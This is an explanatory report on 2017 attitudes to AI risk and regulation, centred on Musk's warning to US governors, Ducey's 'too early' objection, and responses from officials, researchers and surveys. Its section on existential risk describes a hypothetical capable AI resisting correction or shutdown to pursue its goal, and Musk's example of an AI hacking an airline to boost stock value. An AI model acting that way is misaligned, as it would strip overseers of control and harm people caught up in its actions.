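# Public and Elite Attitudes to AI Risk in 2017, and the Objection That It Was Too Early to Regulate

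## AI and the debate about its risks up to early 2017

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as following speech, recognising a face, choosing a move in a game or steering a car. "AI risk" is a loose name for any harm that people fear from those machines, and by 2017 people used it for everything from lost jobs to human extinction. In July of that year Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, asked the governors of the US states to regulate AI before it did harm. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona answered that rules should not come before "we know exactly what we're dealing with". This is a short version of the "too early" objection, which is that nobody should regulate AI yet because it is still in development and nobody knows its harms. The strength of that objection depends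 a lot on what AI could do at the time and which harm the speaker had in mind.

### What AI could do, and what it could not

AI's progress was most visible in games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Programs then beat professionals at poker, which is harder than Go in one respect because players hide their cards and bluff, so a program cannot simply search ahead through positions that both sides can see. In 2015 the poker program Claudico had lost heavily to a team of professionals. Less than two years later, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described a program that beat professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em in a study of 44,000 hands. In January 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

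DeepStack can play poker at expert level but is useless at everything else because its method is specific to the game. Its version of poker has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for anyone to compute a full strategy in advance, so DeepStack works out its strategy afresh each time it has to act. It looks only a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network (a program whose internal numbers its makers tune on examples) to estimate what each possible hand is worth. The team trained one network on ten million randomly generated poker situations and another on one million. Each takes in the size of the pot, the cards on the table and the probability of every hand the players might hold, so neither would help anybody translate a sentence or read an X-ray.

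Machine perception had improved just as fast. Between 2010 and 2017, the error rate of AI systems at labelling images fell from 28.5% to below 2.5%, according to Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress industry growth*, and they had overtaken people at detecting objects, at least in one well-known competition. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's speech recognition system had an error rate of 5.8% on recorded phone calls between strangers, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

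*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, qualifies the claim of "human parity". It reports that human transcribers had an error rate of 5.1% when IBM and the data company Appen let them listen more times and gave them the context of each conversation. The machine of late 2016 therefore matched professionals doing a routine job but made more errors than careful ones.

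Companies were also testing self-driving cars on public roads, usually with a person at the wheel who could take over. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of seventeen experts working for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence expected that self-driving transport "will soon be commonplace".

The same panel found no "general purpose" AI anywhere. Its members wrote that each application took years of focused research and its own careful construction. Voice assistants on phones handled only a limited range of requests. In early 2017, no single program could draft a letter, debug some code and then explain a tax form in response to requests typed in plain language. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived Stanford's index of AI progress, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*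 (2017) that computers still lacked the common sense "of even a 5-year-old".

Official advice followed the same line. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the last months of the Obama administration, officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. They did expect machines to pass people on more and more single tasks. An official who read that report would have come away thinking of human-level machines as a matter for the second half of the 2030s at the earliest. (Forecasts by AI researchers themselves varied a great deal.)

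### Five different harms

In these years, "AI risk" could mean at least five things. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered most of them in a single research agenda. The differences matter because a person could be sure about one harm and dismiss another.

**Lost jobs.** Economists disagreed about how much AI in particular was changing work. White House economists expected automation to threaten lower-wage jobs most and saw a risk that it would widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers, according to the National Science and Technology Council's summary of their analysis.

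AI can cause fatal accidents, for example in a self-driving car or a medical device. Such accidents are difficult for lawmakers to deal with because the same machine may save more people than it kills. Russell and colleagues wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths, their makers "might get not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". People saved by a machine never find out, so only its victims can be identified.

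Software that helps decide who gets a loan or goes to jail may reproduce the prejudices in its data. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel pointed to speech recognisers that worked badly for women and people with accents, but it also thought that well-made software could be less biased than the human officials it assisted. On privacy, the panel noted public unease about AI-enabled surveillance in cities.

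**Autonomous weapons** select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners wanted a ban. Russell and colleagues asked whether anyone could define "autonomy" precisely enough to write a ban, and whether states could enforce it. The Stanford panel left military uses out of its report because its brief was life in a North American city.

**Existential risk** means human extinction, or damage to civilisation from which it could never recover. Of the five harms, it was the furthest from anything that had happened, and concern about it rested on an argument rather than on incidents.

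The argument starts from the possibility that engineers will one day build a machine better than people at most kinds of thinking and give it a goal. Stating a goal exactly is hard. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to collect as much dirt as possible does best by emptying its bin on the floor and sweeping the dirt up again. The vacuum cleaner's owner can simply correct the instruction. A far more capable machine might prevent the correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off or changes its goal, and easier still with more resources and freedom to act. The machine could resist in this way without malice or feelings. If it can also plan better than the people trying to correct it, they may lose control of it permanently. Some versions of the argument add that the machine could improve its own design and go from harmless to uncontrollable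 too fast for anyone to react.

Many experts were unpersuaded, especially by the claims about speed. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. Russell and colleagues accurately reported that the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement but wanted more research. The Stanford panel in 2016 "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

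The Stanford finding concerned "imminent" danger, and one could accept it while agreeing with Russell and colleagues, who did not claim that the danger was near or even probable. They argued that few researchers could confidently call the chance of superhuman AI negligible, given how badly such predictions had gone before. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell and colleagues wrote that a non-negligible chance justifies modest spending on research, as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance. That comparison does not settle the harder question of whether a small and distant chance also justifies regulation, since rules can cost far more than a research grant.

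### How the existential argument reached the public

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. For decades the idea stayed mostly with specialists and science-fiction readers. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about it, *Superintelligence*. That same year Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were among the most famous people in technology and science but were not AI researchers, warned publicly that superhuman AI could end the human race.

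AI researchers joined the debate in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit that works on existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January and afterwards released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By 11 January the signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Musk gave $10 million for research grants on 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

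The letter is milder than its reputation. Its few paragraphs discuss the great promise of AI and the value of avoiding "potential pitfalls", without using the word "extinction". The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not ask for a law, a regulator or a pause. Loss of control comes up only in the accompanying research agenda by Russell and colleagues, after long passages on jobs, liability and software verification.

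The letter's mildness explains why such a wide range of people signed it, and it limits what anyone can infer from their signatures. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed, and so did Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that talk of the risks had become one-sided. Four of the people on the letter's list of prominent signatories (Etzioni, Erik Brynjolfsson, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes) went on to sit on the Stanford panel that found no imminent threat. This was consistent with their having signed, because a signature in 2015 meant support for safety research. Headlines that led with Hawking and Musk made it seem to mean more than that.

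Two years later the Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar in California. In breakout sessions, attendees discussed which basic principles they could all agree on, according to the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The result was the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and about 2,300 other people eventually signed.

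Most of the 23 Asilomar principles concern matters such as safety, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five deal with the longer term, in stronger language than in 2015. Principle 21 names "catastrophic or existential risks" and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", wording that people with very different estimates of the danger could sign. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, but doesn't say who would impose them. The drafters also asked developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, asked researchers to talk to policy-makers, and raised the question of how to update legal systems. None of the principles proposes a regulator, so when Musk, who had endorsed them, asked the governors for regulation six months later, he went well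 beyond what his fellow signatories had agreed to.

### Who could have made rules

In the United States, Congress can pass national laws, and federal agencies can write rules within the powers Congress has given them. The states make their own law on driver licensing, insurance and liability for accidents, unless federal law overrides it. A state could decide, for example, whether to allow driverless cars on its roads, so it made some sense for Musk to address governors.

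The United States usually relied on *sector regulation*, meaning rules for one use of technology that also cover AI when it is used there. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel described the main examples. The Food and Drug Administration oversaw AI in medical devices, including how developers wrote the software. The Federal Aviation Administration regulated drones and required operators to keep them in sight. The Federal Trade Commission dealt with consumer products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with automated share trading. *General AI regulation*, by contrast, would apply to AI whatever its use. It could, for instance, require every developer to register any system above a certain level of capability. Neither the United States nor the European Union had such a law in early 2017.

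The White House was not pushing for broad regulation of AI, as Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) told roboticists. The National Science and Technology Council advised policy-makers to check first whether a product's existing rules covered the added risk, and to adapt them if they did not, while considering the burden on innovation. The Stanford panel also said that it did not want "more" or "stricter" regulation, but it saw a weakness in regulating by sector, because programmers build modern software from ready-made components that may end up in a toy or in a hospital. Holding every component's author to hospital standards seemed unworkable to the panel, but allowing unregulated components into safety-critical machines seemed unwise.

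In the European Union, the European Commission drafts legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt it. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot introduce a bill itself. An EU *regulation* applies directly in every member state. A *directive* takes longer to have effect, because each state must first write it into national law. The EU also had rules for particular sectors, such as cars and medical devices. It had just adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (2016, in force for companies from May 2018), which restricts certain important decisions about people when a computer makes them alone. Because this data law covers some AI in every sector, sector rules and general rules were never completely separate.

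Regulators were already working on drones and medical software when Ducey spoke, so "too early to regulate" was out of date for those uses. The objection has force only against general AI regulation, or against new rules for uses that were still on trial, such as driverless cars. The choice of whether to regulate is starkest for existential risk, because human extinction does not fall within any one sector and no agency was responsible for it.

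Different kinds of evidence about attitudes in 2017 are useful for different questions. A speech or an interview shows what a named person would say to a particular audience, but not how many others agreed. Opinion polls can measure how many people held a view, but where people have thought little about a subject, their answers may depend on the wording of the question. Surveys of AI researchers cover people who know the technology, but only those who chose to reply. Official reports and bills are the best guide to what governments were prepared to do, which was often much less than their members' concerns would suggest.

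## What elected officials and ministers said

Musk and Ducey had their exchange on Saturday 15 July 2017 in Providence, Rhode Island, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association, the bipartisan body of US governors. More than 30 governors attended, according to the association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration*. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada and the association's new chairman, had invited Musk and was launching a year-long programme on innovation called "Ahead of the Curve". The two men had done business before, over Nevada's 2014 incentives for Tesla's battery factory, which Rindels put at $1.3 billion in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*.

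Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* that AI took up only a small part of the hour. Early on, Musk sounded like a deregulator. He told the governors that regulations "are immortal" unless somebody goes back and kills them, and he made fun of old state rules that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every car. Sandoval then passed on a question someone had given him about whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

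### Musk's case and Ducey's objection

Musk's answer covered much more than jobs. An unofficial transcript, The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, includes it in full. He said that regulation usually begins after people get hurt and the public protests. After many years, a government sets up an agency, while the companies concerned fight it. Musk thought this *reactive regulation* had been bad but bearable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because those products had harmed some people without endangering society as a whole. He said AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation, and by the time governments reacted it would be too late. He therefore wanted *proactive regulation*, with rules made before the harm occurred.

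Musk also argued that companies would not slow down by themselves, because a firm that held back while its competitor built AI would be crushed, and its shareholders would ask why it was not going faster. He said only a regulator could tell every firm at once to "pause and make sure this is safe" and let them carry on when it was satisfied. He compared such a regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, saying that hardly anyone, however libertarian, would abolish it and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

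Musk predicted that robots would do everything better than people, and that transport jobs, about 12% of all jobs by his figure, would be among the first to go. He offered no proposal and said he was not sure what to do about it. A second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, records that the governors laughed.

John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, later returned to the claim about civilisation and asked what political leaders should do. Musk said they should first learn as much as possible and look at the pace of progress. He cited AlphaGo's victory and robots that learned to walk within hours. He then imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, hacks an airline's computers to send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tells one side that an enemy aircraft is overhead. This is the vacuum cleaner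 problem with higher stakes, but it illustrates Musk's larger claim poorly, because such a war could be terrible and still fall far short of ending civilisation.

Ducey, a Republican, spoke next. He said he had spent much of his time in office eliminating regulations, and was surprised at the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with, with AI". He recalled an example he credited to Musk, in which somebody proposes a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people demand a ban, and there is then no natural gas. He said he still did not understand "what type of regulations, beyond slow down" Musk had in mind, and added that policy makers don't usually get in front of entrepreneurs.

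Ducey made two objections, though reporters mostly remembered only one. He argued that nobody knew enough yet, and that even a willing governor would not know what rule to write. The second objection was fair, since the regulators Musk imagined had given almost no instruction except "slow down." The gas example was weaker, because Musk had not asked for a ban and natural gas remains in use despite heavy regulation. Ducey did not dispute the claim on which Musk's case depends most, that this harm would leave no second chance. Whether Ducey's argument is sound on its own terms is a question for the later discussion of when to regulate.

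Musk replied that government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, which would first gain "insight" into what AI developers were doing. Once it understood the situation, it should make rules to protect the public. "Once there is awareness", he said, "people will be extremely afraid, as they should be." He expected companies to "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and drive them to China, but said Boeing had not moved to China to escape aviation rules.

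Musk conceded more to Ducey in that answer than the headlines suggested. Both men thought that government did not know what it was dealing with. Ducey therefore wanted to hold off, while Musk wanted to create an agency straight away and write the rules later. Musk's call for an inquiry was awkward, though, because he talked as if he already knew what the agency would find.

Musk moved further in Ducey's direction a few weeks later. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes at length from a Tesla earnings call on which he distinguished insight from oversight and said he was not advocating a stop to AI development. He no longer mentioned a regulator who makes everyone pause. Whether officials accepted or rejected "Musk's proposal" therefore depends on whether the phrase means a compulsory pause until regulators are satisfied or an agency that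 begins by finding out the facts.

### What the reporters kept

Most people learned of Ducey's objection from news reports, which word it differently. Higgins's Wall Street Journal report, *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, quotes him as objecting to rules "before we know what we are dealing with". NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", which matches the transcript.

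By saying "exactly", Ducey set a standard of understanding that few technologies meet even decades after they go on sale. Without that word, he would have been asking only for some understanding before regulation, which hardly anyone would dispute. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant nothing by it. Higgins also reported Ducey's second complaint, that he was unsure what policy makers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown. NPR left that out, so its readers saw only an objection about timing. Rindels left out the objection altogether and described Ducey as asking how governors should respond to rogue robots.

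The most misleading version is an earlier NPR story, KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, which reported that "some politicians" doubted the wisdom of regulating "a technology that's still in development" but named none of them. Ducey is the only governor who expresses doubt about regulation in the transcript, though others may have done so to reporters outside the session. He also gave a different reason. He objected that the technology was not well enough understood, which can't be inferred from its being in development. A drug in its last trials is still in development, but its makers may understand it very well.

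Ducey's later remarks make it doubtful that his objection had much to do with AI in particular, and he would probably have told Musk the same thing about any new technology. In his last year in office, he explained his approach to new industries on the podcast *Tech Roundup Episode 17*, from the Regulatory Transparency Project. He said the state should let the market "figure things out", after which policy makers can decide what public health or consumers require, and "if nothing's necessary, then let's not do anything". He said his administration had found about 11,000 regulations in Arizona and removed more than 2,100. In his first month, he had dismissed an agency head who planned to shut down Uber and Lyft during the Super Bowl. He had also welcomed self-driving cars to Arizona's roads, and a later section covers the consequences.

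### The other governors

Musk had come to Providence partly to lobby against state laws that protect franchised dealers by banning carmakers from selling directly to the public. AP reported that he asked some governors to lift these laws before he spoke. Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, a Democrat, had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked its sales there. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* quoted Edwards's advice to Musk to sit down with the state's dealers and work out a compromise. The subject also came up in Musk's private meetings with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut. Some governors therefore had two requests from Musk that weekend, one to lift a law that shields dealers from competition and another to support a law that protects the public from a disaster. The requests were consistent, but the one about cars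 was much easier to act on.

Hickenlooper's reaction was the opposite of Ducey's. He told NPR the following Tuesday that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. "You could have heard a pin drop", he said, and he compared being in the room to being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. He pictured harms more concrete than the end of civilisation, such as weapons and attacks that cut off a city's electricity or water.

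Hickenlooper agreed with the speaker that AI would develop so quickly that government had to anticipate the problems. He also described how waiting makes regulation harder. Once an industry exists, he said, everyone has a self-interest, and regulation "means taking away something from somebody who's already got it". He proposed a group of governors from both parties to work through possible solutions, as some were then doing with health care, rather than a law.

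It is hard to tell how many others shared his alarm. Seven governors questioned Musk from the floor, and five of them asked about other subjects: solar panels on cars, the hacking of vehicles, cheap petrol, Tesla's share price and NASA. CBS News accurately described both Hickenlooper and Ducey as pressing Musk for more specific guidance. They had opposite starting points but asked nearly the same question about what government should do.

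Eight years after Musk's session, reporters contacted nearly 20 of the governors who had attended, according to an unofficial copy of NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*. Only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, a Democrat, recalled the session in any detail. He said that Musk had been "very, very dark" about AI and had "scared a lot of the governors in the room". Others remembered the session as unremarkable. By then Musk was a polarising figure in Donald Trump's second administration, so some former governors may have preferred to say they remembered little. Even so, the governors Hickenlooper had called spellbound seem to have given the session little thought afterwards.

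### Steven Mnuchin and the robots

The best-known official remark about AI that spring was about jobs, and people have sometimes grouped it with Ducey's. On 24 March 2017, the journalist Mike Allen interviewed US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin at an event held by the news site Axios. According to GeekWire's transcript, Mnuchin said that AI taking over American jobs was "so far away" that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen asked how far and suggested seven years, Mnuchin answered, "I think it's 50 or 100 more years". Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reports that he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future and said he was optimistic.

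Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had studied automation and employment for years, told GeekWire that Mnuchin's remark was "utterly shocking". He blamed automation for much of the collapse in manufacturing employment, which he said caused much of the despair behind rising deaths among white working-class Americans. Amy Webb, a futurist, wrote that Mnuchin was either lying to placate people or "vastly disconnected from reality", in posts reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Trump's treasury secretary on threat of robots taking jobs*. The remark was also badly timed, coming in the same week as two findings listed in *Give Mnuchin a Break*, a Fortune column (Murray, 2017). The accountancy firm PwC put 38% of US jobs at high risk of automation by 2030, and a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research linked each additional robot between 1990 and 2007 to the loss of 6.2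 jobs.

These numbers are weaker evidence against Mnuchin than his critics supposed. A job is at high risk of automation if machines might be able to do it, but employers may still keep the worker for years afterwards. Allen had also asked about AI in the future, while Vardi's evidence and the robot study covered earlier industrial machinery. But when Mnuchin said that the subject was not on his radar, he was telling people that his department wasn't preparing for it, and that criticism holds whatever the correct forecast was.

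Two months later Mnuchin took most of it back. He told the House Ways and Means Committee that he had been talking about something "like R2D2 in Star Wars", Axios reported. He said that robotics had already arrived, self-driving cars would come soon, and workers needed to be prepared. Robitzski, writing for the website Inverse, treated this as a sudden retreat, and it does read like one. Nothing in the March exchange suggests that he meant a robot like R2D2. More charitably, "AI taking over American jobs" could have meant machines able to replace workers in all kinds of jobs. The Obama White House had also thought such machines very unlikely within 20 years. On that reading, his error was to answer a question about the next decade with a forecast about general-purpose machines.

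Neither version includes Mnuchin's views on regulating AI. The only complaint about regulations that Axios recorded from him that morning was about infrastructure. Doubt about job losses does not imply doubt about regulation, since someone who expects AI to destroy very few jobs may still want strict safety rules for driverless cars. Conversely, Congressman John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, was sure that AI would disrupt many jobs but was wary of regulating it.

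### The Congressional AI Caucus

In May 2017 Delaney and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the Artificial Intelligence Caucus. A caucus is a group of legislators who share an interest but have no power as a group to pass laws. Its purpose was to inform policy makers and make sure that rapid innovation benefited Americans, according to the Office of Congressman John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) noted that, unusually for a caucus, it had no clear legislative agenda.

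Delaney, a Democrat, answered Musk in The Hill with *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*. He did not agree that AI was an existential risk, but took the warning as a challenge to Congress to study the subject. He asked readers to imagine that an earlier generation had "put the brakes on" the telephone, radio or the personal computer. He wrote that Congress should work through the issues thoughtfully and "not rush into new programs or regulations prematurely". Apart from Ducey's, this is the clearest statement of the "too early" objection by any official that year.

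Delaney objected on different grounds from Ducey. He told NPR's *Lawmakers Don't Gauge Artificial Intelligence By What You See In The Movies* (2017) that between the AI of the day and drones that could kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention", including rules that government and companies would write together. He expected regulation and thought it would be clear when each rule was needed. Hickenlooper believed that things would move too fast for that. The two Democrats disagreed more about the speed of change than about the merits of regulation, and no evidence available in 2017 could settle how fast change would come.

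Delaney also recognised that waiting could do harm. He compared AI with globalisation, which he thought had been good on balance but had hurt many people, as the government should have foreseen. He called the lack of help for them a "failure of public policy", according to Nextgov, and did not want it repeated. At the same briefing he said it was too early to discuss specific solutions to automation, but he did discuss a few, such as wage support for jobs that society needs but the market does not pay for.

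The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reports that Delaney was joined at that briefing by David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI business, and Dean Garfield, the head of a technology trade association. Kenny had recently written to Congress to reject both a tax on robots and a universal basic income. "Get educated first" was less neutral than it sounded, because the companies most affected by any rules supplied some of the education. This does not show that IBM shaped Delaney's opinion, since legislators who want to learn about a technology will naturally talk to the people who sell it.

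Olson went further than his co-chair. He told NPR that Musk had said AI could take over the world, and "that won't happen". He also said that driverless cars would kill far fewer people than human drivers, and that a lawsuit would settle the occasional mistake. His dismissal of an AI takeover implies that rules against one would never be needed, which is a stronger claim than that it was too early for them. Olson did want colleagues to learn about safety, ethics and data security, and he later gave the caucus's motto as "Educate then Legislate" in his office's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*.

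In December both men joined Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey in proposing a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development*, 2017). The five legislators, from both parties, wanted the government to study AI. That is close to the first half of Musk's proposal, except that an advisory committee, unlike a regulatory agency, cannot go on to make rules.

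### How many officials said "too early"

Most of these officials took no clear position on whether it was too early to regulate AI. Ducey and Delaney clearly said that it was, while Hickenlooper clearly said that government should act before the problems appeared. Mnuchin and Sandoval did not address the question; Sandoval asked about jobs and then turned to Tesla's new car. Cantwell, Young and Markey backed a study, which is compatible with either view. Olson rejected the danger outright, though a looser count would put him on the "too early" side because of his motto.

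This count includes only people whom a reporter chose to quote or whom Sandoval had time to call on before the session ended. Reporters like disagreement, so Ducey was more likely to be quoted than a governor who agreed or was bored. The count also omits what senators said in hearings and anything said by officials outside the United States, such as European commissioners and British ministers. It does show that the objection had supporters in both parties, and that some officials who had just heard the same speech held other opinions. It can't show that officials in general thought it was too early to regulate.

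### Surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023

There does not seem to be a 2017 survey of officials' views on AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, knew of only one earlier survey of US policy makers about AI, which asked 690 local officials about adopting particular uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. Their own two surveys, from five and six years after the governors' meeting, are the closest thing to systematic evidence of what officials think about regulating AI in general.

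CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials for researchers, surveyed random samples of elected county, town and city officials in places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the two surveys allow a rough comparison of officials' views before and after its release. Each survey used a separate sample, so the comparison can show changes in the group but not in individual officials.

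Respondents said how far they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government", on a five-point scale with a neutral middle.

| Share who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Republicans made up 59% of the second sample, compared with 55% of the first, so the rise in support did not come from a larger share of Democrats. Support grew more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

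Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2023 in the particular harms officials expected from AI, such as those involving jobs, surveillance and misinformation. But the share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative on the whole rose from 35% to 55%. That question was also part of an experiment within the survey, so the result deserves less weight. The most likely explanation for the jump in support for regulation is that ChatGPT made AI feel real and current, though other events that year may have contributed. If so, many officials came to support regulation without having learned of any new harm.

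Most respondents also failed to meet Ducey's condition of knowing exactly what they were dealing with. Across both waves, 64% wanted government to regulate AI, while 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about it themselves. At least 16% of all respondents must have held both views, and probably a good deal more did. Their lack of knowledge did not lead these people to oppose regulation. They may have expected somebody better informed to write the rules, since 57% of respondents thought their own local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

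Majorities also backed more specific proposals, with 80% supporting stricter data privacy rules, 72% supporting regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% supporting audits for bias in hiring software. But 58% opposed a universal basic income. The questions asked whether policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, so a respondent could agree that every policy would do so and still think that 2022 was too soon to start, which is roughly what Delaney had thought in 2017.

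Support for regulation among Republican local officials may well have been lower in 2017 than the 43% recorded in 2022, after five more years of progress in AI. If so, Ducey's attitude would have been ordinary in his party. This is a shaky guess, because township and city officials are not governors, those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and the jump between 2022 and 2023 shows how far such opinions can move in a year. The 57% of Republicans who did not agree in 2022 also included people who chose the neutral answer, so not all of them were opponents.

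## What executives, researchers and policy institutes said in public

Ducey objected to writing rules for something nobody yet understood. Many executives, researchers and policy analysts also opposed what Musk had asked for, but most gave other reasons. Some thought the danger was imaginary or far away. Others could not see what a rule would forbid, wanted rules for products but not research, or regarded public fear of AI as a passing panic. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest, so calling them all "too early" makes opinion in 2017 look more uniform than it was.

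### Whether the danger was real, and how near

Some of the quickest replies to Musk's speech came two days later, on Monday 17 July, at a robotics event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, said that those giving these warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more worried about people stoking fear. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics predicted, without giving an argument, "We will always be in charge of our technology". Brooks's point was true of Musk and Hawking but not of Stuart Russell, who had co-written the field's standard textbook and the research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter.

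The best-known reply came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, who took questions in a live broadcast on 23 July (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*). A viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and found it "pretty irresponsible". His main argument was that AI would save lives by making cars safer (World Economic Forum, 2017). He expected many improvements to people's lives within "the next five to 10 years" (Axios, 2017).

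Musk answered on Twitter on 25 July that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Later that day Zuckerberg mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Fortune took this as a retort in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017).

The widely covered quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg settled very little. Both men could have been right, since AI could make cars safer within ten years and much more capable machines could still cause a disaster later. The viewer had also asked Zuckerberg about fear rather than regulation. His argument about cars is a reason not to delay useful products, but someone who accepts it can still want safety rules for those cars.

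Researchers gave fuller answers in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, published within days of the speech. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI called Musk's "obsession" with existential risk a distraction from concerns about jobs and weapons, and asked the public to separate science from science fiction. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's remarks alarmist. He had recently surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. Martin Ford, who wrote a book about robots and unemployment, considered Musk's concern legitimate but put the danger "probably at least 30 to 50 years from now".

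Calling a danger "50 years away" is different from calling it "science fiction", because a distant danger may still need preparation. Walsh was relaxed partly because he expected a "healthy research community", which was already working on safeguards, to have them ready in time. His reassurance therefore depends on some people taking the problem seriously decades in advance.

Yann LeCun of Facebook argued that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence, so a very intelligent machine would not want to take over unless somebody built it that way. Etzioni similarly said that intelligence and autonomy are separate in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology on 4 October (Etzioni, 2017). He gave the examples of AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly but cannot decide to play another game, and a computer virus, which spreads by itself but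 has no intelligence.

This is a good answer to films in which robots come to hate people, but a weaker one to the argument that Russell and others were making, which does not depend on a machine wanting to dominate anyone. Etzioni came close to that argument in the same lecture, when he imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive and the assistant deleting a dataset that had taken years to assemble. He blamed the machine's lack of common sense, which he called one of the hardest things to give it.

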